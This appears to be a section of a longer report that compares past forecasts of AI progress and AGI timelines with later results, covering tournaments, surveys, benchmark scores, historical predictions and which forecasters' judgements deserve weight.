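The finding matters most for definitions of AGI that include an economic result, such as the one in the follow-up to the 2022 tournament. Under that definition, two respondents who expected identical AI systems in 2040 could give different dates if one expected companies to reorganise around the systems within a few years and the other expected this to take decades.

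## How well past forecasts and their reasons have held up

Researchers can't yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050, but they can score shorter-range forecasts by the same people, such as how well AI would do on a particular test by 2025, and they can check AGI forecasts whose dates have passed. In recent years most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but people who forecast AGI for a year that has now passed expected it too early.

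### Short-range questions from the 2022 tournament

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also answered questions about the next few years. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on four tests.

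| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad is a yearly competition for secondary-school students. The experts' median date for an AI gold medal was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, so the result came five years before the first date and ten before the second. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* cautions against reading too much into the medal, because publicly available models had already solved a medium-difficulty problem from the same competition and the new models failed on the hardest one. But the forecasters were asked to predict a gold medal, and they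 expected it much later.

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but this is closer to one success than to four, because all four results came from the rapid improvement of language models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to miss several questions at once. Multiplying each group's probabilities gives odds of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but those figures would be valid only if the results were independent.

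The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate.

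Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecasts were considerably more accurate than their individual ones, but still didn't beat the rule that extends the trend.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

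LEAP's panelists have made similar errors more recently. For example, the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of programming problems, but GPT-5.2 scored 33%. However, a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's article points out that this version of the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the size of the error is uncertain. The score also came from problems released in 2025, and later sets may be harder.

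The panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon is more informative. This horizon is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median will be right only if progress almost stops for the rest of the year.

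Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means the horizon doubles about every seven months, the pace METR had measured for 2019 to 2025. Recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months, which would have given about 6.4 hours. The medians are what we would expect if many panelists relied on the older trend, though they don't show how panelists reasoned. The same panel's median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from May, a model would reach eight hours in early 2027.

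A forecast about mathematics may also have come true early. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If that probability is spread evenly over 15 years, it comes to 4 percentage points a year, or about 5 by November 2026, when Levent Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof still awaits official recognition. An early success is consistent with a forecast of 60% by 2040, but the experts probably thought a later date more likely.

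People who expected rapid progress made better short-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey by AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The table compares their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
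|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
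| Americans who consider computers and technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Among the forecasts of AI's effects on the world, the revenue forecast had the largest error, and it was too low. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but that explains only some of the error. Revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, to at most about $19 billion. It grew almost fivefold. Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the actual revenue, but only 58% of those ranges did, so these respondents were overconfident.

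Forecasters clearly expected too much on only one test, SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the test may partly explain this. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59% of those 138, or about 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, so a score of 88% may have been out of reach regardless of ability.

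*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He has a reason to welcome this result, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he also reports that progress was faster than he had forecast.

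### Forecasts that came too early

The most famous errors were forecasts that AI would advance faster than it did. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five other cases, including the Dartmouth conference of 1956, whose organisers hoped for a significant advance in one summer.

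We can't conclude from these failures that AGI forecasts are usually too early, because until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can fail only by being too early. Someone who said in 1965 that it would take until 2100 may be badly wrong, but nobody can know yet. A forecast of a narrower milestone is a fairer test because we can measure how late the milestone was. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a computer would fool about 30% of judges in a short conversation. GPT-4.5 fooled 73% in 2025, so he was wrong by 25 years at most.

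Company leaders have also missed dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent forecasts whose dates have passed and counts only one as correct, the olympiad gold medal. The four it counts as missed are:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists unnecessary by 2021 (Hinton is a researcher, not a company leader);
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
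- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then.

The site is anonymous, its ratings are its own judgements, and its sample is the loudest predictions, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right. Counting hits and misses also treats a prediction that came true a few months late the same as one that came true decades late. Anthropic has since reported that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, so Amodei's forecast came true at his own company, though not across the industry. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. That adjustment would have made Amodei's forecast right about Anthropic's code, but it would not make Hinton's forecast about radiologists right.

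The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. The project later found that progress was running at about 65–75% of the forecast pace. At 70%, a development forecast for two years ahead would take almost three. This error is much smaller than Simon's, but events in 2025 barely test the scenario's most dramatic claims, which concern AI speeding up its own development.

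### "Always twenty years away"

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 predictions published since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint where the author gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) placed AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. So did 13 of the other 33 (39%), and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They considered this weak evidence for the joke, and concluded that experts' predictions were no different from non-experts'.

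They also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. The data gave this little support, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The conclusion about experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column for how each person reached the prediction, where "expert authority" mostly meant an expert's opinion without further reasons. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by each predictor's field.

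| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The joke therefore describes AGI researchers and futurists fairly well, but other AI researchers much less well. People who think AGI is near are more likely to make it their career, which may explain much of the difference. The groups are also small. This range covers 15 years rather than the original ten, so more predictions would fall into it anyway.

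Published predictions also overrepresent people with something exciting to announce. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most apparently didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. The predicted wait in the AI Impacts surveys has also changed, falling from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, which is close to the proverbial twenty years.

Predicting the same wait year after year can be reasonable. If AGI depends on an idea that researchers have a 3.4% chance of finding each year, the median wait is 20 years, and it stays at 20 years for as long as they haven't found it. But at that rate, they would have a seven in eight chance of finding the idea within 60 years, so someone who has said "twenty years" since the 1960s should by now suspect that the yearly chance was lower than they thought.

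### Which reasons failed

The tournament teams wrote down the reasons for their forecasts, and several of their arguments for slow progress have held up badly. Some forecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost less than $40 million, because costs had been stable at about $10 million and companies were economising. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the tournament's forecast for that run was already wrong when the results appeared. Another team worried that if training costs kept growing at the same rate, they would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company could pay. Costs didn't grow that fast, so the team was right that the trend couldn't last, but this was a poor reason to expect investment to stop. The four largest spenders put $410 billion into data centres and other assets in 2025.

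One team in Hadshar's collection inferred from materials science that researchers had already made the easiest advances in AI, and expected progress to slow. The capabilities index has risen faster since 2024. Five teams cited the poor record of earlier predictions, such as Kurzweil's for 2019. That record was a bad guide to test scores over the next three years because it consisted largely of forecasts about the distant future, while AI in 2022 had a steep recent trend that forecasters could have extended.

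In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected low Cybench scores often argued that the tasks were hard, without looking at how quickly scores were rising. Others thought companies would hide good results to avoid alarming people about hacking. Epoch AI also reports that some forecasters doubted that models could give beginners meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of this risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met the standard for "high".

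Other arguments for slow progress have held up better. One tournament team cited driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem takes about 10% of the work. Driverless cars did take far longer than early forecasts predicted, and AI agents still have trouble with reliability. Another team pointed out that most human behaviour isn't digitised, which remains an obstacle to building robots and to automating jobs that people learn by doing. Seven of the nine teams recorded the argument that AGI might need new breakthroughs as well as more compute and data. Nobody can settle that until AGI exists, though reasoning models are a sign that some of the necessary changes may come quickly.

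Arguments for fast progress have failed too. Simon's generation had programs that proved theorems and played draughts, and expected the same methods to work on larger problems. The methods mostly failed there because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. Later forecasters, as Armstrong and Sotala describe, often assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, without showing that no new ideas were needed. Some tournament teams hoped quantum computers would speed up AI progress, but they have made no noticeable contribution since 2022.

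Hinton based his forecast about radiologists on a stronger argument, that neural networks were rapidly improving at reading images. They did improve, but reading images is only part of the job, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Recent forecasters can make a similar error when they infer from AI's good results on programming tests that it will replace programmers.

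A striking result can also make forecasters overreact. After OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, up from 2%, the median forecast in the 2025 survey went from about 30% too low to about 10% too high.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes a lot of ordinary work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. They expect people to be reasonably good at predicting when grind will succeed and bad at predicting when an insight will come. The successful forecasts of recent years fit this view, since they mostly extended trends in compute and test scores. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, though they thought the problem's long history suggested that it wouldn't be solved soon. Fourteen years later, a mathematician working with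 AI appears to have proved it.

### Why a missed test score may not change an AGI date

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on tests didn't necessarily set their AGI dates too late. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to win olympiad gold in 2035 and a single system to have the tournament's four abilities in 2060. AI won gold ten years early. A forecaster who gave those same dates should now expect the second milestone in 2050 if she had assumed it would come 25 years after the first. But if she chose 2060 because she thought some other ability would take that long, she can keep her date, since the gold medal is little evidence about that ability.

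Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much can be learned about AGI from test scores. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate on tests related to AI research than people who expected it by then, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Even RE-Bench, a test of AI research, is much tidier than the real work. It gives a model one well-defined problem at a time with quick feedback, whereas a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and several tasks at once.

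An older set of forecasts had similar results. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored 69 forecasts that had come due by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of AI papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies. Overall, the forecasts weren't biased in either direction. Prieto doubts that all these measures are relevant, since the computing questions were largely about supercomputers that are little used for AI.

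AI revenue in 2025 is the best evidence against treating test scores and usefulness as entirely separate, since it was almost twice what even a very optimistic group expected. Forecasters should also consider why they underestimated test scores. Those who expected AGI late because they thought investment would fall or progress would soon slow should move their dates earlier, because those expectations have failed. Doubts about continual learning are still a reason to expect AGI late.

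### Whose forecasts deserve weight

AI researchers know the technology best but rarely practise forecasting. Armstrong and Sotala summarise research finding that experts judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. A doctor who diagnoses infections gets that feedback within days, but a researcher who forecasts AGI for 2047 may retire before learning the answer and will never get a second attempt. Researchers can partly make up for this by breaking the problem into questions that will be answered sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* does this by collecting predictions that anyone can check after the year ends.

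Superforecasters have practice, but on short-range questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study which found that they judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. A forecast for 2050 reaches about 30 times as far as the 300-day forecasts. AI systems now match superforecasters on short-range questions, and one won a major forecasting competition in September 2026, but they have no long-range record either.

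In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted results on AI tests less accurately than experts did, which is a reason to trust them less on this subject. They seem to have adjusted since, because they gave earlier dates for the eight-hour time horizon than LEAP's experts did. We can't use the tournament to identify better judges of long-range questions, because the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100.

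Company leaders see unreleased models and have recently predicted the pace of progress more accurately than most. They also have a financial reason to give early dates, because they raise money from investors who are betting on AGI. Their inside knowledge helps most in predicting what their next models will do, and much less in predicting whether a missing idea will take three years or thirty to find. Uncertainty about how long that will take accounts for much of the spread in AGI dates.

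The next direct comparison between the two groups is the tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, though it may not teach us much. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times as much probability as the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct answer 99% and the experts 91%, which gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2050.
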